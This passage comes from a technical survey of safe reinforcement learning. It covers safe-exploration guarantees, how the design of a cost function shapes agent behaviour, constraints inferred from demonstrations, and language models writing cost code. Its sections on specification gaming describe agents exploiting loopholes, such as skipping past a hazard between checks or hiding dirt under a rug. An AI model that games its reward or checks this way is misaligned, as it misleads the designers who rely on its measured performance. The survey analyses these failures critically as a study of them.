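*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) applies this to a simulated rover on real Martian terrain data, where slopes of up to 29 degrees count as safe. Here g is minus the tangent of the slope, and L is 0.08. Suppose the rover has measured a slope of 20 degrees, so g exceeds the safety threshold by 0.19. At these settings, the method's error bound is at least 0.08, however many measurements it has. Subtracting 0.08 leaves a margin of 0.11. If g changes by at most L per grid cell, cells up to 0.11/0.08 = 1.38 grid cells away are safe. These include the four adjacent cells but not the diagonal ones, which are 1.41 away.

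The method relies on slope being a graded measure. A cost that is 0 on safe ground and 1 on unsafe ground can jump between one cell and the next, so a reading of 0 is no evidence about the neighbouring cells. The rover must also be able to reach each new cell through safe cells and get back, which excludes the flat floor of a steep-sided crater. Murali and colleagues assume that the rover knows where each action leads, starts in a safe place and has a correct value for L, and that measurement noise is limited. Under these assumptions, they prove that with high probability the rover never enters an unsafe state, which is a far stricter guarantee than a limit on average cost.

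Earlier methods of this type mostly use Gaussian processes, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Cheng and colleagues avoided this growth by fitting their Gaussian process to only the latest 1,000 or so data points. Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements and keep running totals for every cell. A new measurement changes only the totals of nearby cells, so an update takes the same time however much data the rover has collected. On the Martian terrain, exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing with their method and 10.73 seconds with SNO-MDP, an earlier Gaussian process method.

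The paper also reports 1,979 certified safe cells, compared with 674 for SNO-MDP, but the higher figure can't be right because the 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe. The speed advantage is more believable, since it follows from how the method works. However, the new method expands its safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations. For a real rover, more iterations mean more driving, which could easily matter more than ten seconds of computing.

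SNO-MDP also comes with a safety proof, but it entered an unsafe state once during exploration when Murali and colleagues tested it. The violation doesn't contradict the proof, which allows a small chance of failure and holds only under certain conditions. Murali and colleagues used different settings from those in the original SNO-MDP paper, and these may not have met the proof's conditions.

### How far a safe set can grow

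The rover knows how it moves and has to learn which places are safe. Yang and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the agent has the safety rule but doesn't know exactly what its actions do. The agent starts with an uncertain model that gives a set of possible next states for each state and action, and this set must include the true next state.

From this model, the algorithm computes a feasible zone, a collection of state-action pairs that are safe to try. It gives every pair of a state x and an action u a number G:

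G(x, u) = 1 if x breaks the rule; otherwise G(x, u) = γ · max over x′ of [ min over u′ of G(x′, u′) ]

The maximum over the possible next states x′ selects the worst outcome, and the minimum over the agent's next actions u′ selects the best response. If the worst case leads to a violation after n steps, G equals γⁿ. If the agent can avoid a violation forever, G is 0. The pairs with G = 0 make up the largest feasible zone under that model.

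As the agent explores the zone, it refines its model by replacing each set of possible outcomes there with the one it observes. Having fewer possible outcomes enlarges the zone, and a larger zone provides more data. The process ends at an equilibrium, where neither the zone nor the model can improve any further. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone can't grow this way without some assumption of continuity. To add a new pair, the agent has to rule out some possible outcome outside the zone, but all its data come from inside. Without an assumption that connects the two, the agent can't use those data to rule out anything outside.

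Small changes in L greatly change the result. Yang and colleagues simulated an object that the agent pushes left or right along a line, keeping its position and speed within limits. The true value of L for this system is 1.73.

| Assumed L | Rounds before exploration stopped | Share of the true feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

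Overestimating L by 16% left the agent with about 1% of the space it could have used. An underestimate is worse, because the algorithm may then rule out outcomes that do happen, and the guarantee fails. Yang and colleagues advise starting with an overestimate and lowering it until exploration makes progress, without going below the true value, which the designer doesn't know. The statistical method they suggest for estimating it from recorded data helps, but the estimate can still be too low.

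How much of the zone the agent finds also depends on what it knows at the start. In the runs above, it had an exact model of its behaviour near the resting position. With an exact model of only the resting position itself, it found 0.04% of the zone. The method also requires a lot of computation. Even this toy problem has 6,355 state-action pairs, and the worst-case running time grows with the cube of that number, so one more state variable with 20 possible values would multiply that time by 8,000. Yang and colleagues suggest using neural networks to scale up, but they tested the method only on small grids.

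### Handing over to a safe policy

A designer may not know which states are safe but still have a policy that works safely, if not very well. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) builds on such a policy, called the prior, which can come from an imperfect simulator or recorded data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, uses the usual budget d on expected total cost.

SOOPER also trains a world model, a group of neural networks that predict the next state, reward and cost. Disagreement among the networks serves as the measure of uncertainty. Before each action aₜ that the exploring policy proposes, the algorithm computes

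Φ = (cost so far) + γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ)

where Q is a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking that action and then following the prior for the rest of the episode. It is pessimistic because SOOPER adds a penalty for the model's uncertainty at every predicted step. If Φ is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior takes over until the episode ends.

Suppose the budget is 10, and ignore discounting. The agent has incurred a cost of 4 and proposes an action with a predicted remaining cost of 3 and an uncertainty penalty of 2. The total is 9, so the agent goes ahead. That step costs 1, which brings the cost so far to 5. For the next proposal, the predicted cost is 4 and the penalty is again 2, for a total of 11, so the prior takes over. The switch comes in time because the previous check already included the cost of handing over immediately afterwards. If the prediction was pessimistic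 enough, the expected total from that point was at most 9. The proof of safety applies this argument at every step.

After each episode, SOOPER updates the world model and trains the exploring policy inside it, where violations are harmless. A simulated episode ends whenever the real agent would have to hand control to the prior policy, and the exploring policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can safely earn more by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect informative data. As the model improves, the uncertainty penalty shrinks and the agent can safely go further before handing over.

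Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected discounted cost stays within budget in every episode of training. A further theorem bounds the total reward lost during training compared with the best safe policy. The bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Both results need several things in advance:

- The prior must keep within budget under every version of the environment that the initial model allows.
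- The model's error ranges must contain the true behaviour.
- The environment, reward and cost must change smoothly, with known Lipschitz constants.
- Random disturbances must follow a known type of distribution.

The theorems also assume that the cost function is known. In the experiments, SOOPER learns it from data, and an appendix extends the argument to that case by adding the uncertainty about cost to the predicted cost.

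SOOPER was tested on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a Safety Gym navigation task, with five seeds each. The priors were trained on versions of the tasks with altered physics, to create a gap like the one between a simulator and the real world. SOOPER was the only method tested that stayed within budget on every task throughout training. The other methods included a Lagrangian-type method and SAILR, an earlier algorithm that also falls back on a backup policy.

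They then started with a prior from a simulator and trained a small remote-controlled race car on a real track, where it had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended with about twice the prior's reward and stayed within budget throughout. It also stayed within budget when they used a prior trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving instead. This is better evidence than a simulation because nobody designed the car's real tyres and motor delays to fit the theorem's assumptions. The task is still small, though, and error ranges estimated from disagreement between neural networks aren't guaranteed to be correct.

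The guarantee also limits only the expected cost of an episode, so the car could still hit a tyre. Wendl and colleagues list guarantees about particular states as future work.

### Errors in the constraint itself

All of these guarantees apply only to the cost or constraint that someone supplied. The same is true of offline learning methods that identify infeasible states from recorded data and of safety filters that take their rules from ordinary language.

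The Martian rover's safety measure is slope, so the method would certify a flat patch of soft sand as safe, and more slope measurements would only reinforce that conclusion. The race car's cost is its kinetic energy whenever it overlaps a tyre, plus 1 for each step outside the arena. If a person stood on the track, hitting them would add nothing to this cost. SOOPER might be cautious on the first approach, because its model would be uncertain there. But each collision would be recorded with zero cost, so the uncertainty penalty would shrink and the prior would take over less often. Even with these collisions, the car would stay within its budget in every episode, as the theorem guarantees.

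## How a cost function encodes a safety rule

Even a rule as simple as "do not enter the hazard circle" can be written as a cost function in several reasonable ways. The choice affects how early the agent gets a warning and which routes it can take.

### One rule written four ways

Suppose the hazard is a circle with a radius of 1 metre, and x is the robot's distance in metres from its edge. Here are four possible costs, each of which is 1 on every step inside the circle. They differ outside it:

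- The entry cost is always 0 outside the circle.
- The margin cost is 1 within 1 metre of the edge and 0 elsewhere.
- The distance cost is 1 − x/2.5, or 0 beyond 2.5 metres.
- The contact-time cost is 1 − T/2.5, where T is the number of seconds until the robot would reach the circle at its present speed and heading. It is 0 if T is above 2.5 or the robot isn't heading for the circle.

The robot drives straight at the circle at 2 metres per second, enters it, and backs out at the same speed. The simulator computes the cost every half second.

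| Step | Distance from the edge | Entry | Margin | Distance | Contact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 2.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 m | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | inside | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 m, reversing | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.5 m, reversing | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The entry cost assigns steps 0 to 3 the same value as driving across an empty floor. Because this cost is sparse, the agent must enter the circle and link the cost to the earlier steps before it can learn that the approach is dangerous.

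The other three costs give a warning, but it may come too late. If the robot needs 1 metre to stop from this speed, it is already in an infeasible state at step 3, when the margin cost first rises above zero. The distance cost starts 2.5 metres out, which is early enough at 2 metres per second. At 4 metres per second, the same brakes need 4 metres, so the distance cost starts too late. The contact-time cost would start 10 metres out at that speed, because it is based on time to contact.

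In *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems*, Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about control barrier functions. They replaced distance with the shortest time in which a pursuer could force a collision. In simulated chases against much faster pursuers, this delayed collisions for longer than a distance-based barrier did.

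The next two trips to compare never enter the circle. On the first, the robot makes the same approach but turns back half a metre from the edge. On the second, it goes around the circle, staying half a metre from the edge for five steps (the totals count only those five).

| Trip | Entry | Margin | Distance | Contact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the circle and backs out | 1 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
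| Turns back at the last moment | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Goes around the circle | 0 | 5 | 4.0 | 0 |

The entry cost is the same for the near miss and the trip around the circle. The margin and distance costs are higher for the trip around the circle than for the trip that entered it. With a budget of 3.5 on either cost, the robot could drive into the circle every time but could not always go around it. The contact-time cost ranks the three trips sensibly, but it is zero throughout the trip around the circle, even though a small steering error there would put the robot inside the circle.

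Designers of driving agents have combined a cost for collisions with one based on time to collision. *CARGO* (2026) uses a weighted sum of two terms. One is 1 when a collision occurs, and the other depends on the time to collision with the nearest vehicles ahead and behind. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025), a car penalized for short times to collision could still crash, particularly early in training, so the designers added a penalty of 50 for each crash.

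### Graded costs and early warnings

A graded cost can help an agent avoid a forbidden region before entering it only if the cost starts outside that region. In the benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, the cost of some hazards grows with the robot's depth inside them, but it is zero until the robot enters. *SAMBA* (2020) used a cost that starts earlier, for a pendulum that had to avoid angles between 20 and 30 degrees. The cost started 45 degrees before the forbidden range on either side and rose steadily towards the middle.

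The best shape for a cost function also depends on the algorithm. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tried a cost equal to how much closer the robot had moved to the nearest hazard, or zero if it had moved away. With this cost, CPO quickly reached zero violations but lost much of its reward, while PPO-Lagrangian ended close to zero violations and kept a satisfactory reward.

All of these warnings change the total cost of a trip, so they change which policies fit the budget. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) avoids this by spreading the original cost over the steps without changing the total. An expert labels each recorded trajectory as safe or unsafe, and a model learns to predict the label from the steps so far. The cost of a step is the change in the prediction. If the prediction runs 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 1 as the robot approaches and enters the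 circle, the steps after the first cost 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to the original 1. The costs of a near miss must still add up to 0, so they have to turn negative as the robot moves away. The best policy stays the same, but the agent gets a cost signal to learn from at every step. The method is offline and needs recordings of past violations.

### Memory, several costs, and scale

The entry, margin and distance costs depend only on where the robot is. The contact-time cost also depends on its velocity, so an agent that observes only the robot's position would have to remember the previous step. A rule such as "do not enter the circle twice" depends on the robot's earlier path, so no function of its current position alone can express it. A designer can add a count of past entries to the state, much as Sauté adds the remaining budget, or define a cost for the whole trajectory. Liu,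 Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that a trajectory cost can express more, because it needn't be a sum of costs for separate steps. However, the agent then has to work out which steps caused the cost.

A robot that must avoid both people and vases can have a separate cost for each or one weighted sum of the two. With a sum, the agent can make up for hitting a person by touching fewer vases, and the weights determine how many fewer. Setting a separate limit on each cost prevents this but makes learning harder. In *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), plain PPO-Lagrangian earned rewards of only 1.5 and 0.2 on two tasks with several constraints. A version with an update designed for such tasks earned 16.7 and 30.6, with costs that were no higher.

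The size of a cost is meaningful only relative to its budget, so multiplying both by 10 leaves the same policies acceptable. It can still change training a great deal, because the usual Lagrangian update adds η(J_C − d) to λ. With the larger numbers, λ rises ten times as fast and multiplies a cost that is ten times as large, so the penalty for the same behaviour rises a hundred times as fast unless the designer also reduces η.

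Negative costs cause a different problem because they can cancel positive ones. He et al. tested a cost that was positive when the robot approached a hazard and negative when it moved away. Under this cost, a robot that drives into the circle and back to its starting point has a total cost of zero. Neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian eliminated violations with this cost.

### How a cost goes wrong

The simplest error is to leave out a hazard, as with the race car whose cost function did not include people. The time-to-collision term in *CARGO* covers only neighbouring vehicles, so a pedestrian stepping into the road adds nothing to it. A cost function can also omit the conditions that make a situation dangerous. Liu and colleagues note that a safe gap between merging cars depends on speed, congestion and weather, but one highway task in their survey uses a fixed minimum gap of 20 metres. A car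 travelling at 40 metres per second, the speed limit in a companion task, covers that gap in half a second, while a car in a slow queue needs far less than 20 metres.

Some costs depend on quantities that are available only in a simulator. He and colleagues object to hand-set safety margins for this reason, as the code needs the size of each hazard and the robot's distance from it at every step. In other cases, the designer can measure the danger but the agent can't observe it. Suppose the circle is dangerous only while a machine beneath it is on, and the robot can't tell when it's on. The robot can learn only the average danger. Depending on the budget, it will avoid the circle even when the machine is off, or cross it even when the machine is on.

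#### Agents that do nothing

A cost or budget that is too strict can produce an agent that does nothing. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot hand with CPO to turn a pen without dropping it. Each drop had a cost of 1 and could happen only once per episode, so a budget of 0.01 allowed one drop in a hundred episodes. As they lowered the budget, the hand dropped the pen less often but got worse at the task. At a budget of 0.01, it stopped moving.

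They attribute this to the agent's early experience. At first the agent often fails wherever it goes, so it learns to predict danger everywhere. It then stops exploring and never collects the data that would correct the prediction. In a grid world with water around an island, their agent moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same outcome on a slippery frozen lake. An agent without a shield stayed near the start, while a shielded agent learned to reach the goal. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent could take a short, risky path or a long path that was within budget, but it overestimated the cost of the long path and took neither.

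An agent that does nothing breaks no safety rules, so a low cost is good evidence only if the agent also does its job. When Mani and colleagues periodically reset the island agent's network to make it explore again, it failed far more often in training and performed little better. Their method trains a network to predict how many steps away the nearest danger is, and adds the prediction to what the agent observes. On four tasks with five seeds each, this reduced failures during training and sped up learning. But the prediction covers a limited number of steps, so the start of a long one-way track towards a cliff would still look safe.

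#### Behaviour that meets the formula but not the intent

An agent can also keep its cost low in ways the designer never considered. The simulation above checks the robot's position every half second, and the circle is 2 metres wide, so a robot going faster than 4 metres per second could cross it between two checks without incurring the entry cost. An agent that earns more reward by moving faster might well learn to do this.

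Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small example in which the reward has the loophole and the cost is meant to close it. A robot in a 5-by-5 room can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and its reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts cells without visible dirt. After training on this reward alone, the robot covered two of the four patches of dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each patch covered, and another 1 if the episode ended while the robot was still carrying dirt. For any episode in this room,

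gain on the sensor = dirt delivered + cost

so the cost measures exactly how far the sensor overstates the robot's work. With a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost, the trained robot covered nothing and delivered two patches.

Osei describes this as eliminating the gaming, but the robot's final run still had a cost of 1. Since the robot covered nothing in that run, the cost must have come from the other loophole, picking up dirt and never delivering it. Demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch, also contributed to the improvement. In an earlier version that gradually lost these demonstrations, performance fell back towards that of the original robot. Designers can't write a cost for loopholes they don't know about. Osei had designed the room and knew both ways to cheat, which made the exact equation possible.

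### Evolving a cost function

*AutoCost* was an early attempt to find a cost function automatically. It was motivated by the finding that agents trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian kept entering hazards in Safety Gym after training had converged, even with a budget of zero. Lowering the budget further didn't solve the problem. No policy can meet a negative budget, so CPO ignored reward and tried only to reduce cost. It reached zero violations at a budget of −1 but lost much of its reward. PPO-Lagrangian did about the same as with a budget of zero.

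He and colleagues instead searched for a second cost to add to the original one. Each candidate was a tiny neural network with 41 adjustable numbers, which turned the robot's hazard readings into a cost. The search repeated three steps:

1. Train one CPO agent and one PPO-Lagrangian agent with each of 50 candidates.
2. Keep the 10% of candidates whose finished policies had the fewest violations. If more than 10% had none, keep those with the highest reward.
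3. Create new candidates by adding random noise to the survivors or rescaling them.

With the best candidate cost function, both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO converged to zero violations on the task used for the search. The same function also worked without a new search when the task changed to pushing a box or avoiding pillars, and when the robot changed to Car. On the four-legged Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, and CPO never learned the task. These results cover five seeds. Reward was lower than without the extra cost.

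The evolved cost was high right next to a hazard, so the search had in effect found a safety margin. A large hand-set margin also produced zero violations, but with much less reward. Neither algorithm brought the combined cost down to its budget of zero, even after the robot had stopped entering hazards, so both kept optimizing to reduce it. This worked well, but a policy can therefore violate the constraint it was trained on and still have a true cost of zero.

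"Zero violations" describes only the finished policies. Each round of the search required 100 training runs, and the search scored candidates only after those runs had converged. On physical robots, these runs could easily cause far more collisions than the final policy would prevent. A designer could evolve the cost in simulation and then use it on a real robot, where it might also reduce violations during learning. However, He and colleagues ran all their experiments in Safety Gym, a simulator.

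*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) uses an added cost to reduce violations during training. Its algorithm stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds cost near them, because cost networks tend to underestimate danger. The paper reports far fewer violations with similar reward. Like other methods that learn from violations, it can't prevent the first one.

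### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

People often follow safety rules they would struggle to write down. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover such rules from expert demonstrations. It usually assumes that the reward is known, so any reward an expert passes up counts as evidence of a constraint.

Suppose experts cross a room containing the hazard circle, and the reward favours short paths. An agent that knows only the reward drives straight through the circle. The experts never did, so the algorithm marks some of the states on that path as forbidden and trains the agent again. The new path cuts through another part of the circle, and the algorithm marks states there too. This continues until the agent behaves like the experts. In one early version, which Liu and colleagues describe, the algorithm looks for the set C of forbidden states and actions that does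 the following:

maximise log P(C rules out a trajectory) − α|C|  subject to C ruling out no demonstration

P is the probability for an agent that knows no constraints and favours high reward. The first term therefore favours constraints that rule out high-reward trajectories, and the second, weighted by α, keeps the set of constraints small.

The second term is necessary because many constraints fit the same demonstrations. If every expert passes to the left of the circle, the hazard could be the circle, a larger circle, or a wall across the whole right side of the room. Forbidding everything that no expert did would fit the demonstrations perfectly, but it would leave the agent unable to do anything new. A preference for small sets avoids this, but it also discards hazards that never affected the experts' choices. If a second circle is in a corner where no expert had a reason to go, the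 demonstrations contain no evidence of it, and the agent may drive into it when its next task leads there. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), the budget is also unknown, so the algorithm has to learn both the cost and how much of it is acceptable.

Even unlimited demonstrations may not reveal the rule itself. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under idealised conditions, the algorithm recovers the hazard together with every state from which the hazard is unavoidable. An expert who avoids the hazard must also avoid those states, so the demonstrations can't separate the two. The researchers tested this with a circular obstacle and two simulated cars. The inferred constraint was close to the circle for the agile car but noticeably larger for the car with weaker steering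 and speed control.

The learned constraint is useful for the car that supplied the demonstrations, because it gives the early warning that an entry cost lacks. But it transfers badly. An agile car that learned from the clumsy car's constraint would avoid places where it could drive safely. An inspector would also find that the learned constraint doesn't match the written rule, even if the algorithm had worked perfectly.

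Most of these algorithms also cause dangerous exploration, since the agent tests each unfinished constraint by acting on it. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by using only safe demonstrations. The method learns a model of how the robot moves, then uses it to simulate small random changes to an expert's actions. If a changed version would earn more reward than the original, the expert presumably had a reason to avoid it, so the method treats it as a violation. This inference is certain only if the expert was optimal and the model's predictions are correct.

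They compared the method with ICSDICE, an offline method that also needs data from policies that may break the rule. On four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true unsafe regions averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On five simulated robots, policies trained with the inferred constraint had 35% to 97% fewer violations. For an ant-like robot with a forbidden area, violations fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000 steps.

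The inferred constraints are still too inaccurate to rely on alone. The best match was an overlap of 0.82, in a maze with a disk-shaped obstacle. A planner using that inferred constraint broke the true rule on 8% of its steps, while the same planner with the true constraint never broke it.

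## Language models that write cost functions as code

A designer who can state a safety rule in a sentence may not need demonstrations or an evolutionary search to turn it into a cost function. The designer can describe the task and the rule in ordinary language, and a large language model can write a short program that computes the cost from the robot's state. An engineer can read this program, which is hardly possible with the 41 numbers of an AutoCost network. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) estimates that one call to GPT-4 takes 1 to 10 seconds, while a simple reward function takes microseconds. Calling the model once and running its code millions of times is therefore far more practical than calling it at every step.

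### Reward code and safety instructions

Researchers first used this idea for rewards. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a goal in plain language and a description of the environment as Python classes, and asked for reward code. When they ran the code and sent any error messages back to the model, the error rate fell from 10% to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks, policies trained on GPT-4's rewards did about as well as policies trained on expert-written rewards, or better.

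An example in Text2Reward shows how a safety requirement gets left out. A robot can open a cabinet by pulling the handle or the edge of the door, and pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot. A user who asks only for an open cabinet hasn't ruled out pulling the edge. Text2Reward shows the user a video of the trained policy, the user replies "use the door handles", and the model rewrites the code. But the user discovers the omission only by watching the robot pull the edge, after a full training run in which it could have done so many times.

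In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues automated the feedback used to improve reward functions. GPT-4 read the environment's source code and wrote 16 reward functions at a time. The researchers trained an agent on each, scored the agents on the task, and gave the best function back to GPT-4 with a record of how the value of each term had changed during training. Each search repeated this for five rounds, and they ran five searches per task, for up to 400 training runs. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

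A search like this selects for whatever the score measures. In *DrEureka* (2024), Ma, Liang and colleagues explain that a simulated robot can often score higher by overloading its motors or moving unnaturally, so Eureka tends to favour reward functions without safety terms. Language models do sometimes write safety terms. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) sorted the parts of 200 LLM-written reward functions for a racing game, and collision avoidance was among the ten most common kinds. However, the search will tend to discard functions with safety terms that lower the score.

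DrEureka addresses this problem by putting safety instructions in the prompt. For a four-legged robot that had to run at 2 metres per second, the prompt also asked for a steady torso, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. The final reward code multiplies terms for speed, height, posture, joint limits and smoothness. If any joint is past its limit, the joint-limit term is 0, so the whole reward for that step is 0, which is less than the robot would earn by standing still. Despite the safety instructions, the search ranked candidates only by how closely the robot kept to its target speed.

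On the real robot, the policy from plain Eureka didn't walk, while DrEureka's policies averaged 1.66 metres per second. This comparison overstates the effect of the safety instructions, because DrEureka also varied the simulated physics during training and the Eureka baseline did not. With the DrEureka reward and no variation in physics, the robot still walked at 1.21 metres per second, so the safety terms probably made most of the difference. But speed doesn't measure harm, and DrEureka has no cost separate from the reward.

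### The cost design problem

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *E2CFD*, describe their work as the first to use a language model to design cost functions for safe reinforcement learning. They start from an older definition that Eureka also uses, the reward design problem: find the reward function whose trained policy scores best on a separate test. Their cost design problem is a tuple ⟨M, π_M, F⟩. M is a constrained Markov decision process, π_M is the policy that a learning algorithm produces from the reward and cost, and F is a fitness function that gives any policy a single score. The goal is to find the cost function C whose trained policy has the highest F. For a budget d, they suggest

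F(π) = J_R if J_C ≤ d, and −n if J_C > d

where n is a very large number. The best cost function is then the one that leads to the most reward within the budget.

This definition works only if J_C is the true cost. If J_C were computed from the candidate C, a function that always returned zero would satisfy every budget, and the search would favour it. Someone must therefore already be able to recognise a violation. That is easy in a simulator with marked hazards, where a new cost function is useful because agents can learn from it more easily than from the original. The definition is much less useful to a designer who has no reliable record of violations.

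### From a prompt to a combined cost

E2CFD searches for a cost function in rounds:

1. The language model receives a description of the task, the safety requirement, and the original reward and cost code, which shows it the variable names and coding style. It writes several candidate cost functions.
2. For the starting set, the designers add some cost functions of their own, written without much tuning.
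3. A syntax test removes code that doesn't compile, and a person rejects any function that clearly contradicts the safety requirement.
4. The system trains an agent on each remaining candidate for a set number of epochs, then scores the agent with a scoring function that the language model also wrote.
5. It adds the candidates together, weighting each by its normalised score, and trains another agent on the sum. If this agent beats all earlier ones, the system keeps the sum as the best cost so far.
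6. The language model receives the best sum and writes the next round of candidates.

Only the human reviewer guards against a cost function that runs without errors but doesn't express the intended constraint. Wang and colleagues kept the reviewer because the model often overlooks requirements when the prompt is incomplete. Later work has made the automatic checks stricter. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) runs each new reward function on dummy inputs in a sandbox that allows only basic operations, and gives the model up to three more attempts if the code fails. This protects the computer from bad code, but a penalty with the wrong sign would still pass the test. *The End of Reward Engineering* warns that language models can write plausible reward functions that are unsafe, and suggests restricting them to safe templates, which could at least set the sign of a penalty in advance.

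The weighted sum in step 5 can smooth out a crude cost, but it can also preserve a bad one. Suppose the candidates are the entry, margin and distance costs for the hazard circle, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5:

| Trip | Entry | Margin | Distance | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the circle and backs out | 1 | 3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Turns back at the last moment | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Goes around the circle | 0 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

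The sum starts to rise two steps before the robot enters the circle, which gives a warning that the entry cost does not. But the safe trip around the circle has a higher total cost than driving into it, because two of the three candidates have that fault and together have most of the weight. The system normalises the scores but not the costs, so a candidate that returns values ten times as large as the others can dominate the sum even with a mediocre score.

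### A penalty without a budget

To train an agent, E2CFD simply adds the cost to the reward:

new reward = R(s, a) + C(s, a)

C acts as a penalty here, so a dangerous step lowers the total, which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise. Wang and colleagues liken this to Lagrangian methods, but E2CFD keeps the penalty fixed throughout a training run, and the optimiser never uses the budget d. The budget can influence the result only through the prompt and the scoring function, so the search has to adjust the penalty between training runs, whereas Lagrangian methods adjust λ during training.

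Under a fixed penalty, the delivery robot takes the short route either always or never. With a budget of 2, F rules out always taking it, so the search can find only the policy of never taking it, which earns 6 instead of the 7.6 possible within the budget. With a budget of zero, the policy the search finds earns as much as the budget allows.

### Results on one navigation task

Wang and colleagues tested E2CFD on StaticPoint-Goal, a Safety Gym task whose hazards stay in the same place in every episode. The Point robot starts at a random position and has to reach a goal. They fixed the hazards to make the cost functions easier to interpret and to avoid layouts that no agent could solve. But an agent can memorise a fixed layout, and a cost function that works for one arrangement of hazards may fail for another. Each agent trained for a million steps, with three seeds. The comparison included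 plain PPO and five constrained algorithms: PPO-Lag, CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP.

With a budget of 10, E2CFD ended with by far the lowest cost. This is weak evidence of its quality, because the constrained algorithms only had to keep their cost within 10, and all except PCPO did. A budget of zero gives a fairer comparison. Under that budget, some algorithms no longer completed the task, while E2CFD did, and its average cost was the closest to zero. CPO kept costs lower across individual episodes but did very poorly at reaching the goal.

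A separate experiment compared early evaluation, which scores the agents after a short period of training, with late evaluation. It also compared two scoring functions by the same language model:

| Method | Task completion | Hazard exposures per episode | Training time relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 100% | 0.220 | 1.00 |
| First scoring function, late evaluation | 100% | 0.000 | 1.60 |
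| First scoring function, early evaluation | 100% | 0.023 | 1.08 |
| Second scoring function, late evaluation | 87% | 0.013 | 1.79 |
| Second scoring function, early evaluation | 100% | 0.039 | 1.11 |

Every version of E2CFD reduced hazard exposure by more than 80% compared with PPO, and the best one eliminated it. That is a large effect for such a simple method, but it was measured on only one task with three seeds. The best version's true exposure rate may also be above zero, since even if the robot had completed 1,000 test episodes without touching a hazard, the rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000.

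The table also shows that the results depend heavily on the scoring function. With late evaluation, the second scoring function led to a policy that failed to reach the goal in 13% of episodes. The search itself could not show which scoring function was better. Wang and colleagues found out by measuring task completion and hazard exposure, which they had defined themselves. They suggest trying different scoring functions for different needs, but then a person has to do much of the work that the language model was supposed to take over.

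A more serious problem is that the cost and the score can share an error. If the prompt doesn't mention that part of the floor is slippery, the model may omit it from both. An agent could then slide across that floor in every round without lowering its score, and the search would have no signal for correcting the cost. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) also has a language model choose the measures of success. It found that the average candidate reward fails, so a designer needs many runs to get a good one, and each run uses those measures to select the best candidate.

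It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the language model. E2CFD's final cost did better than the two best hand-designed ones in the study, but the search started with both hand-written and LLM-written costs, and the experiments didn't include a search without the LLM-written ones. Some of the gain may have come from reweighting the designers' own functions.

### Hazards encountered during the search

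Like the AutoCost search, E2CFD has many agents explore before it produces a finished cost function. Each round uses one agent for each candidate and another for the weighted sum. The table doesn't include these agents' exposures, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often agents entered hazards during the search.

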